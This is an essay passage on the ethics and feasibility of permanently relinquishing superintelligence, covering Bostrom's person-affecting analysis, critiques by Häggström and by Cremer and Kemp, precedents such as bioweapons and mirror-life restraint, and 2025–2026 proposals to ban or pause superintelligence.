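The philosopher Robert Adams offers such a reason in a passage Bostrom quotes in his 2013 paper. Adams thinks of humanity's future as a "vast project, or network of overlapping projects" that the human race generally shares. It includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the search for scientific and philosophical understanding, the arts, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren. He thinks people owe this project some loyalty, and that both its connection to the past and the quality of life at any given time matter.

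Extinction would end the project, and Bostrom infers that Adams would also object to anything that drastically reduced its scope. It's less clear that giving up superintelligence would reduce it that much. People could go on improving their laws, writing music and raising children for a million years. The search for knowledge would suffer most, because some discoveries may be beyond human minds. But a superintelligence that made all the discoveries might break the continuity that Adams values, since people would no longer be pursuing the project themselves. On his view, permanently giving up superintelligence may be a serious loss, but much less serious than extinction.

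Bostrom mentions other reasons to avoid existential catastrophe that also apply better to extinction than to peacefully giving up superintelligence. An existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences, but people who freely chose to give up superintelligence would be getting what they wanted. People may also have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them and not be "the failing link in the chain of generations", but a humanity that lived on without superintelligence would still be passing it on.

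### Objections to the 2026 paper

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves the impersonal view, on which possible future people count too, for later work. He writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. On an online forum, he told critics of the paper that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thought it could be part of a more complicated view, or one of several theories given weight in a "moral parliament", and that it was worth working out what each part implied.

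These disclaimers did not satisfy the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He fears that readers will remember the surgery and the deaths, while Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one view implies. Häggström also blames him for publishing this half of the analysis first, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the other half is published. When a forum reader predicted similar misuse, Bostrom called it plausible and said the same was true of much of his other writing. He pointed out that his papers of 2002, 2003 and 2013 had focused on the impersonal view. He had planned to include that view in the new paper too, but left it out because of the length and might never get to it.

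Bostrom's earlier papers show that he hasn't ignored future generations throughout his work, but they don't help a reader who sees only this one. He states the paper's restriction openly, but the abstract still presents risky surgery as the right comparison without adding that it is right only if later generations don't count. Häggström isn't simply defending the total view against a rival, since he wrote in 2016 that he would be uneasy if politicians took literally Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives.

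Another objection is that the model measures people's well-being and ignores most of what they want. Häggström expects that ordinary people would reject even a 1 percent risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. Many want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another, but he thinks its effects on timing roughly cancel out, because grandparents want a safer launch for their grandchildren while the young want an earlier one for their grandparents. His argument covers only concern for people who are already alive.

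In the forum discussion, a critic noted that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and much longer for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that they spend much less on such plans than on amenities for current citizens, so caring about existing people is closer to ordinary politics than counting all possible people equally. Both observations are consistent with people caring somewhat about later generations, but less than about themselves. Even a little of this concern changes the result a lot. One reader changed the model so that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, this change lengthens the best delay from nine years to about twenty and reduces the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

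Another criticism compares launching superintelligence with killing 97 percent of humanity and giving everyone else 1,400 more years. In the simplest model, the killing is exactly as good as a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. A person who cares at all about later generations should prefer the killing, because the survivors could have children. Yet hardly anyone would consider it acceptable, so the launch seems even less acceptable. Bostrom replied that the model only shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that a lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. The difference between killing and allowing is less convincing when people launch a machine themselves and believe it will probably kill everyone.

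The model also treats death as the worst possible result. Critics feared that a superintelligence loyal to a few powerful people could trap everyone else in servitude, which might be worse than dying. If the harm of failure equaled the benefit of 1,400 years of good life, the break-even risk in the simplest model would be a little under 49 percent. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

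Other readers objected that superintelligence and death are not the only options, since ordinary medicine might slow ageing, and people could have their bodies frozen in the hope that later doctors will revive them. Bostrom's paper allows that if people became confident that a medical breakthrough would slow ageing by 90 percent within five years, they might sensibly postpone superintelligence for fifty years, but it assigns no probability to such a breakthrough. In the discussion, he agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait. He thought existing methods of freezing might be good enough, but hardly anyone uses them, and research on ageing had been slow. A society that gave up superintelligence and cured ageing by other means would remove most of the person-affecting case against its decision.

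Finally, Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient can choose risky surgery for herself, but a launch imposes the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it. Häggström concedes that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the approval of a solid majority of the world's population. In the forum discussion, Bostrom wrote that the outcome would probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the important question was how people might push it in a better direction. That may be a good forecast, but it doesn't give anyone the right to go ahead without asking. A permanent ban needs consent too, because it would deny dying people a treatment that some of them would risk everything to get.

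## The charge that the option of never building was ruled out in advance

Häggström wanted most of the world's population to approve before anyone launches a superintelligence. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, make a broader complaint about consent. They argue that a small group of scholars decided which futures count as failures without asking anyone else. They first circulated the paper in 2021 and later revised it as a book chapter.

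They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, a utilitarian form of the total view, and strong longtermism. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, we should choose what is best for the very long run. Together these views imply that a technologically mature civilisation could contain enormous value, and that failing to reach technological maturity would be an existential catastrophe.

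Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that no single author has to fit exactly. This is a reasonable way to describe a school of thought, but it makes the charge harder to test, because one author's words can be held against another who never agreed with them.

### Values inside the definitions

Cremer and Kemp give Bostrom some credit for openness, because readers can see that his definitions favour advanced technology and can reject them for that reason. They are more suspicious of later definitions, which use the terms "potential" or "expected value" without specifying what is valuable. They argue that writers who use these definitions then assume the same values as Bostrom. *The Precipice*, for example, devotes much of its last chapter to expansion into space. It also treats a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, and they find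 no explanation of why such a life would have to be bad.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that Ord's plan is circular. He would leave the question of humanity's potential to a long reflection once humanity is safe, but nobody can tell whether that potential is safe without some idea of what it is. This is a small problem for extinction, which they agree most people want to avoid. It is a bigger problem for permanently giving up superintelligence, because some people will see that as a danger to guard against and others as a way of becoming safe.

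To show that few people share these values, they cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of whom were men. Neither figure measures whether the public would regard a technological plateau as a catastrophe. They guess that most people would not, which is plausible, but they acknowledge that a view's popularity is not evidence of whether it is right.

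Cremer and Kemp compare a nuclear war that soon kills everyone with a billion years in which people live sustainably and fairly without major technological progress. Both are existential catastrophes by Bostrom's 2013 criteria. They object to "equating these outcomes as morally equivalent". The criteria alone don't do that, but Bostrom also wrote that stagnation was comparable in seriousness to extinction, and their objection applies to that remark.

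The philosopher Émile Torres, who formerly published as Phil Torres, shares many of these objections but is more worried about what believers might do to people alive today. Cremer and Kemp cite Torres and the philosopher Peter Singer for the concern that almost any action can seem justified if it might help humanity survive to expand beyond Earth. In a 2021 essay against longtermism, Torres rejected the argument that humanity needs advanced technology to outlive the sun, arguing that technology is far more likely to kill everyone long before then. Cremer and Kemp are milder critics who don't think most supporters of the approach want to justify atrocities, and they would reform the study of existential risk by giving ordinary citizens more say.

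### Three ways an option drops out

An author can rule out permanent relinquishment by classifying it as a failure, by declaring it infeasible, or by mentioning it only as the policy of a misguided regime. An answer to one of these moves may not answer the others.

Classifying the option of never building superintelligence as a failure rules it out only for people who also accept a rule such as maxipok, which tells them to avoid that kind of failure above all. Declaring it infeasible rules it out whatever people value, since nobody can choose what can't be done. Mentioning it only as the policy of fanatics has a subtler effect, because readers never consider whether sensible people might choose it.

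Bostrom's 2002 example of a government that stops progress was a fundamentalist movement safe from revolt. Cremer and Kemp found a similar example in *The Precipice*, where Ord describes "desired dystopias" that most of their inhabitants want. In one of them, people "completely renounce further technological progress". Ord thought that natural dangers would then be certain to destroy them. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody has shown why people couldn't protect themselves with present technology and better use of resources. They see no reason why people who want to stop asteroids must also develop every dangerous invention. This reply is even stronger if humanity gives up only superintelligence, because people could then keep improving telescopes and rockets.

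The table applies the three moves to four choices that a cautious humanity might want to consider.

| Choice | Classified as a failure | Declared infeasible | Linked only to misguided regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent global ban | Yes, if humanity can't reach maturity without superintelligence | Somebody would eventually evade it | Only tyrants or fanatics would impose it |
| Keeping to narrow AI, built for particular tasks | Yes, on the same condition | Companies would keep pushing past the limit | People who are content with less look complacent or deceived |
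| Halting the research that leads to superintelligence | Only if the halt never ends | Work would move abroad or underground | The halt looks like hostility to science |
| A public veto | Only if people never withdraw it | Secret or foreign developers would ignore it | Voters look indoctrinated |

People who accept all three moves can still ask when to build superintelligence, which technologies should come first, who should build it and how safe it has to be. These questions leave plenty of room for caution, but anyone asking them in this way is assuming that somebody will eventually build it.

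Cremer and Kemp describe the result as a trap in which humanity must either develop technologies so dangerous that it needs constant surveillance, or stop, which by definition is an existential catastrophe. They also find the claim that nobody can stop ironic, because longtermists fear "lock-in", in which humanity loses the ability to change course, and a world that can't avoid developing dangerous technologies is already locked in.

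### What the completion conjecture says

Cremer and Kemp's sources for this "technological determinism" include Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, which predicts that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could give them. But Bostrom's prediction holds only "if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

Bostrom allowed that a person could accept the conjecture and still expect these efforts to stop, since it doesn't say that they will continue. It also sets no date. It concerns what people will be able to do, and he noted that they may never use a capability they have obtained. In the same essay he wrote that his view of technology doesn't require past growth to have been inevitable; if history were run again, the Industrial Revolution might never have happened.

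All this makes the conjecture less deterministic than its critics suggest, but it still counts against a narrow ban, because its condition concerns research in general and would still hold if humanity gave up only its work on superintelligence. A supporter of a narrow and permanent ban therefore has to reject the conjecture. Bostrom described how it might be false: people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research goes on.

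Past bans can't settle whether the conjecture is true, because a ban could hold for five thousand years and fail in the next thousand. Suppose a ban has a 5 percent chance of failing in each century. It then has about a 90 percent chance of lasting two hundred years (0.95²), but less than a 1 percent chance of lasting ten thousand (0.95¹⁰⁰). So someone who believes that permanent relinquishment is hopeless can still think a ban is an excellent way to gain two centuries.

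In a shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom gave rivalry between countries as a reason to expect development to continue. In the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. This wouldn't happen in what he calls a singleton, a world order with only one independent decision-maker at the highest level, because it would have no outside competitors. That helps explain why world government appears so often in his examples of stagnation.

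Cremer and Kemp object that competition doesn't always select the most effective technology. For centuries people used glass and steam engines mainly in ceremonies. In the early Industrial Revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than steam engines, but factory owners chose steam because they could put the engines in cities full of desperate workers. These examples are good evidence that technology doesn't follow a single fixed path, but weaker evidence that people can hold back a profitable machine, since the factory owners chose steam for profit.

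### Restraint in practice

Cremer and Kemp's main example of successful restraint is weather modification. The United States tried to extend the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention then prohibited hostile changes to the environment, which Cremer and Kemp think curtailed further research. But the convention covers only hostile uses, and generals had little reason to keep a weapon whose effects were hard to predict.

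Biological weapons are a harder test, because states wanted them. Soon after signing the 1972 treaty, the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. Other countries were suspicious, but the treaty didn't provide for inspections, and they learned how large the programme was mainly from scientists who defected. The Soviet Union and then Russia thus cheated on the ban for about two decades, even though the technology had hardly any commercial value.

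Restraint has been more successful with human cloning. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has proved that a cloned human was born. Many countries prohibit the practice, although the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. People have given up little by holding back, since few want a cloned child and most attempts in animals fail.

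More people might want to edit an embryo's genes in ways that later generations inherit, for example to prevent disease. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to proceed until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. A small team had broken a worldwide norm with ordinary laboratory equipment, and the public found out because its leader wanted the credit. The norm may have deterred many others, but nobody knows how many.

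### The call not to create mirror life

The most recent case began in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating "mirror life". Most of life's molecules exist in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite forms. Immune systems, viruses and predators recognise molecules by shape, so they might not recognise the bacterium, which could then spread through people and ecosystems.

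The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists had considered mirror organisms a long-term goal until they became convinced of the danger through their analysis, published in a 299-page technical report. They thought the technology was at least a decade away. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, they recommended against making mirror bacteria even as an experiment in a highly secure laboratory. But they would allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

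As KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (roughly "The danger of mirror life") describes their proposal, nobody should create mirror bacteria until there is convincing evidence that they are safe. This condition may be hard to meet, because the most direct evidence would come from studying a mirror bacterium, and the proposal forbids creating one. People who want to ban superintelligence until someone proves it safe face a similar difficulty.

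The restraint seems to be working so far. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning know of nobody still trying to create mirror bacteria. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded related projects, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus. In 2025 the synthetic biologist John Glass called for laws against building mirror life. He also said that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation would not support such work, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

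In 2026 the discussion reached governments and international bodies. In a brief published by the United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" but rated those of mirror molecules as low. In July, KZ24 reports, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent the creation of mirror life anywhere in the world, and a conference in Singapore discussed the subject on 28 September. But advocates were still asking countries to agree not to fund the work, so the restraint was largely voluntary nearly two years after the warning.

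A ban on mirror life that covers only the final step becomes harder to enforce as the earlier steps become routine. According to BBC Science Focus, a group formed to study the danger warned at the end of 2025 that other biological research might inadvertently make mirror life easier to create. Any ban on superintelligence would face the same problem.

The table compares these cases with superintelligence. The entries are rough judgements.

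| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Ease of detecting a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile weather modification | Almost none | Low and unreliable | Moderate, since natural weather can hide it |
| Biological weapons | Almost none | High, though hard to control | Poor, because the work resembles medical research |
| Human cloning | Low | Almost none | Poor before birth, better afterwards |
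| Inherited gene editing | Possibly high | Low | Poor unless someone tests the child |
| Mirror bacteria | Low, as the useful products are mostly single molecules | Low for a state that wants to survive | Moderate, through orders for unusual materials |
| Superintelligence | Enormous | Possibly decisive | Good if it takes huge computing sites, poor if ordinary computers are enough |

None of the other technologies combines great commercial value with great military value. Restraint has worked best where few people wanted the technology, and the Soviet programme suggests that states may not restrain themselves when they expect a military advantage. The record therefore gives little support to the claim that humanity could hold back superintelligence for long.

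It doesn't prove the opposite either. A state might want superintelligence less if it believed it would lose control of the machine, just as a government has little use for mirror bacteria that would also kill its own people. The mirror life researchers gave up a goal of their own once they were convinced of the danger, but they had few investors to disappoint and no rival about to overtake them.

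### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers so rarely consider how to stop new technologies if those technologies cause most of the risk. Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) partly answers them by arguing that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better governed. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, the world can't reliably stop every state from doing so, and some people will always have destructive motives.

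Bostrom considered restricting technology as one of four ways to make such a world safe. He judged that "in its general form, technological relinquishment looks exceedingly unpromising", because it would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere. He added that even if people could do this, the resulting permanent stagnation would be harmful enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

He was much more favourable to giving up "particularly perilous directions". He wanted to discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because cheaper enrichment would help more people make bombs while lowering the price of nuclear energy only slightly. He wrote that the world would ideally go backwards in this area. He also advised people not to work on biological weapons and to think twice before speeding up DNA synthesis machines. Cremer and Kemp warn against the opinion that all progress must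 continue at all costs, but that was not his view.

Giving up superintelligence falls between ending all invention and avoiding one method of enriching uranium. It would affect far more than a single laboratory technique and might sacrifice a great deal, but most science could continue. We therefore can't judge such a ban from either the argument against general relinquishment or the uranium example.

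In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković makes a different argument against the dismissal. He writes that repairing a car also looks "exceedingly unpromising" in its general form, because a car has tens of thousands of parts. A mechanic succeeds by knowing which parts do what. Ćirković therefore wants researchers to map how technologies depend on one another, so that people can identify the dangerous branches in advance and avoid developing them.

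Such a map would help with Verdoux's complaint that planners can't foresee the dangers. Ćirković admits that critics may find the task too complex, but replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. People already know roughly where the superintelligence branch is, however, and disagree mainly about whether it leads to disaster. A good map could also show reckless people where to look.

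The other two remedies that Bostrom discussed at length were extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software checked for preparations for mass destruction. Cremer and Kemp call this kind of policing his "preferred solution" and fear that autocrats could use the idea. Bostrom wrote, however, that he was making no judgement in the paper about the overall balance of arguments. They reply that he published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and promoted the ideas in a talk with over 2.5 million views.

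Bostrom compared the remedies unevenly, though he didn't endorse the tags outright. He immediately counted the likely losses from relinquishment against it, but announced that he would say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of policing and global governance because, he wrote, these are well known. He later gave them a paragraph, warning that a captured world government might permanently end political progress. Readers who want to compare that danger with the losses from giving up a technology have to make most of the comparison themselves.

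Strong governance also weakens the claim that bans are infeasible. Bostrom wrote that, with effective global governance, the world could prohibit all states from using a dangerous technology destructively, and he mentioned artificial intelligence as one that might call for this. The inspectors who enforced that prohibition could also enforce a ban on building it. But he recommended these powers of governance because they would make it "safe to continue scientific and technological development". If humanity ever had them, it could choose to continue or to stop, and the argument that stopping is unrealistic today wouldn't settle that choice.

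### What the replies answer

The simplest reply to Cremer and Kemp is that a definition is not by itself a recommendation, as Bostrom made clear in 2013. This is correct, so the wording alone doesn't forbid relinquishment. But when Bostrom rejected general relinquishment in 2019, he used the classification to measure how much would be lost. He was using the label in place of an argument about value, and a person who doesn't think a peaceful plateau would be terrible has no reason to accept that step.

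Another reply is that Bostrom defended very long delays in *Astronomical Waste*, as did Ord in his plan for a long reflection, so it is unfair to accuse them of wanting technology as soon as possible. Cremer and Kemp's complaint is narrower and concerns advice to governments. They note that *The Precipice* names AI as the greatest risk of the next hundred years and accepts that slowing it down could help, yet recommends research on making advanced AI safe instead of a moratorium or a survey of citizens. An author can value delay in theory and still not recommend it because it seems unrealistic. That choice then depends on the claim that delay is infeasible, which needs better evidence than it has received.

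People who study existential risk are often willing to stop dangerous research in biology, but not in AI. In a note, Cremer and Kemp suggest that the reason may be desire rather than feasibility, because AI is central to the techno-utopian future and experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not. That is possible, but the difference in commercial value explains the same pattern. Mirror life doesn't help to decide between the explanations, since it is both easier to give up than AI and less important to transhumanists. A better test would be a very profitable technology that plays no part in any imagined utopia.

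Cremer and Kemp also ask why slowing some technologies and speeding up others should be more feasible than an outright ban, since both require planners to know which technologies are dangerous. One answer is that a slowdown can do some good even if a few countries refuse to join, whereas a ban on something that could kill everyone fails completely if one of those countries builds it. That favours slowing down as a first step, but it is no reason to exclude a ban where only a few companies or states can build the technology.

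As a remedy, they propose letting citizens' assemblies and other democratic bodies decide which risks to take. They point out that citizens are often more cautious than governments, and that many experts complain about the public's fear of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A public veto would make relinquishment an option again, but people might not choose it. Voters who are old or ill might prefer to take the risk, as Bostrom's 2026 calculations suggest. A permanent veto would also bind later generations, who are no better represented in today's assemblies than in the scholars' definitions.

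Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of what might kill everyone from the ethical question of which societies are worth having. Permanent relinquishment would then belong to ethics, and nobody could dismiss it as one more risk to reduce. But the new vocabulary could be biased too, in favour of relinquishment. If people discuss only extinction, never building superintelligence may seem harmless, even though it could deprive later generations of cures and discoveries they would badly want.

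The charge no longer fully applies to Bostrom's work, because his 2026 paper treats never launching superintelligence as a real choice. But the paper does so only for people now alive. For people who might live later, he has not published a comparison that assigns a value to a contented future without superintelligence and weighs it against the chance of something better.

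## Proposals to ban or pause superintelligence, and whether any is permanent

Most people who campaign against superintelligence today want humanity to wait until something has changed, though a few want it never to be built. The exact wording of their proposals matters because a worldwide ban that never ended would probably count as permanent stagnation under Bostrom's 2013 definition.

### Bans with a condition for lifting them

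In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable.

This is a conditional prohibition, but "not lifted before" sets only the earliest time it could end. A government could keep the ban after both conditions were met and still be doing what the signatories asked. The signatories also don't name anyone to judge whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough.

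The organisers seem to have had a delay in mind, since they describe the signatories as people who "oppose a rush to superintelligence". The blogger thezvi read the statement the same way in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He also reports the organisers' poll, in which 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. The statement proposes a conditional ban, so the poll doesn't show how many of the 64 percent would still object once scientists thought superintelligence was safe.

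The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, believes that superintelligence would kill everyone by default and wants to delay it "for as long as necessary". Four of its researchers drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research, but people would keep access to today's safe applications.

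The halt would last until AI development "can proceed without these risks", meaning extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious people. The researchers presumably mean that the risks should be acceptably small. Taken literally, though, the condition is impossible to meet, because people can misuse any powerful technology, and a government that wanted a permanent ban could insist on that reading.

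MIRI's phrase "for as long as necessary" describes a delay, though the delay would be permanent if nobody ever learned to make superintelligence safe. MIRI doesn't claim that making it safe is impossible. It says the problem of giving a superintelligence safe goals is "not on track to be solved" before the leading companies build one, an objection about timing that more time could resolve.

### Bans meant to last forever

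Stop AI, a group that uses non-violent civil disobedience, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. Its main argument is that no experiment could show that such a machine will never want something that leads to human extinction, so "we should never build it".

Stop AI demands certainty that a superintelligence would be safe, but nobody can be certain about any choice, including the choice to live without superintelligence in a world of asteroids and engineered viruses. No experiment can prove that a bridge will be safe forever, yet people use bridges because the risk is small and a collapse kills only the people on or under them. A superintelligence might kill everyone, so it is reasonable to demand much stronger evidence that it is safe. Stop AI would have a better argument if it named a level of risk it considered too high and gave reasons to think researchers could never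 get below it.

Stop AI also fears mass unemployment and the end of democracy, and it believes that "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence". Anyone who shares that belief has a reason to want a permanent ban, even if safety research could make superintelligence perfectly safe.

Stop AI's demands cover much more than superintelligence. The group wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It would eventually limit the training of any neural network to 10^12 operations. It seems to have confused total operations with operations per second, because it compares this limit to the speed of a 2011 IBM computer that performed 80 trillion operations per second. An ordinary laptop can perform 10^12 operations in seconds, so the limit would end nearly all machine learning, including the specialised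 tools that the group says it would allow.

Stop AI also wants a federal agency whose members must believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. It fears that anyone else would fail to enforce the ban. But if new evidence convinced an official that control was possible, that official would no longer qualify, so the agency could never recommend lifting the ban.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with a similar aim. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. According to his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had established safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Violators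 could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

The office's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly, to include any system that can match human performance across a wide range of tasks and any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This could cover a machine that matches an average person at most tasks but doesn't come close to the best human minds in practically every field. Sanders and Casar justify the ban by saying people can't control such systems, but the summary makes no exception for systems that people can control.

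The summary gives no condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence, but a later Congress could repeal it, since "permanent" in ordinary legislation means only that the law has no expiry date.

### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this now (Fortune, 2026) and that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they call for neither a stop nor a pause.

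The letter therefore proposes nothing that could become permanent by itself. But the tools would also make a permanent ban easier to enforce, because inspectors who can verify a slowdown can probably verify a stop.

In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), sponsors of state AI safety laws asked the AI companies to slow down together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities. Unlike proof of permanent safety, this could happen within a few years, but the companies would need an agreed way to compare the two kinds of progress.

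Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also wants to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting", and that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger.

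Amodei added proposals for legislation at the end of November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that they include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Waiting that long each time would limit a company to four to six such steps a year, so the rule would slow development but not end it. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considered the waiting periods too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration.

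The last column of the table applies Bostrom's 2013 definition and assumes that nobody can reach technological maturity without superintelligence.

| Proposal | Scope | Who decides | Condition for lifting, or stated end | Permanent stagnation if governments did exactly this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Nobody named | Not before scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Only if the conditions are never met, or governments keep the ban anyway |
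| MIRI researchers' draft agreement | Large-scale training and dangerous research | A coalition led by the United States and China | When development can proceed without the risks | No, unless "without" means no risk at all |
| Stop AI | General-purpose AI, and eventually most neural networks | Governments, starting with the American one | None | Yes, if every country joined and never changed its mind |
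| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks | Congress and a new federal agency | None for superintelligence; safety rules for the wider pause | Yes, if the ban became worldwide and nobody repealed it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research | The American government and its partners | Not applicable, since it asks for no ban | No |
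| Amodei's plan | The speed of progress at leading companies | Companies first, then governments | Safety work keeps up with each new model | No |

Even the two permanent bans cover only machines. They would leave the biological route to superintelligence open if people could do the research without the computers the bans would restrict.

### How a pause could become permanent

Matthew Barnett raised the possibility of an indefinite AI pause in a 2023 essay, and Bostrom worried about the same outcome in an UnHerd interview that year. Häggström noticed hints that Bostrom favoured moving quickly in Bostrom's October 2025 interview with Jonas von Essen. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom warned that a tightly enforced global ban might never end.

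A ban might last because nobody can meet the conditions for lifting it. As with mirror bacteria, the best evidence of safety would come from studying what the ban forbids. Scientists could study weaker systems instead, but they might not learn enough from them. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

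However, he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so on his view a halt now would give researchers much more to do than a halt in 2023. But if researchers learned everything they could from present systems in fifteen years and still didn't know how a superintelligence would behave, waiting longer would bring them no closer to the consensus that the ban requires. They might then need permission to build something slightly more capable, under strict controls.

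Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict what dangers a model may pose. Common Dreams reports this as a criticism of Amodei's plan, because regulators could approve a model that later proved dangerous. The same problem would keep a ban conditional on safety in force, because regulators couldn't tell when the condition had been met.

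Enforcement could also grow until it is hard to dismantle. Suppose a treaty limits training to 10^25 operations, but every year better algorithms halve the computing power needed for the same result. The treaty would have to lower its limit to about 10^22 after ten years and about 10^19 after twenty to keep preventing the same systems. One modern AI chip, running at full speed, can perform 10^19 operations in under three hours, so inspectors who began by monitoring a few enormous sites would end up monitoring individual chips.

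States could avoid this by also forbidding research on better algorithms. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids it, along with research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors could then keep watching only large sites, which is less intrusive. But they would also have to watch what researchers study and publish, and the ban would cover more of computer science. Either way, the enforcement agency would gain powers that it might resist giving up.

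Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a separate bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that ensure Americans' safety and prosperity. The ban would continue until new legislation "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the bill's text as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. If Congress were deadlocked, construction would remain illegal even if most members thought the reason for the ban no longer applied.

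Toby Ord would choose this kind of default for superintelligence. In a July 2026 conversation with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he preferred a moratorium to a pause. A moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it, whereas development resumes automatically after a pause. He thinks humanity hasn't shown that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the legitimacy to create it. His default protects people from a premature launch, but neglect alone would be enough to keep the ban in place.

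Ord described another way a ban could last, though he meant it as encouragement. Around 1900, many intellectuals expected that people would use genetic engineering to change future generations as soon as they knew how. People now have some of that ability, but hardly anyone uses it. This is because most people came to think it was wrong and stopped wanting to do it, not because there were inspectors in every laboratory.

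If people came to feel the same way about superintelligence, a permanent ban would need much less surveillance, and Kurzweil's objection about totalitarian government would be much weaker. But the ban would be less likely to end, because few people would want to reconsider it. Proposing to lift it might seem as strange as proposing to breed better citizens does today.

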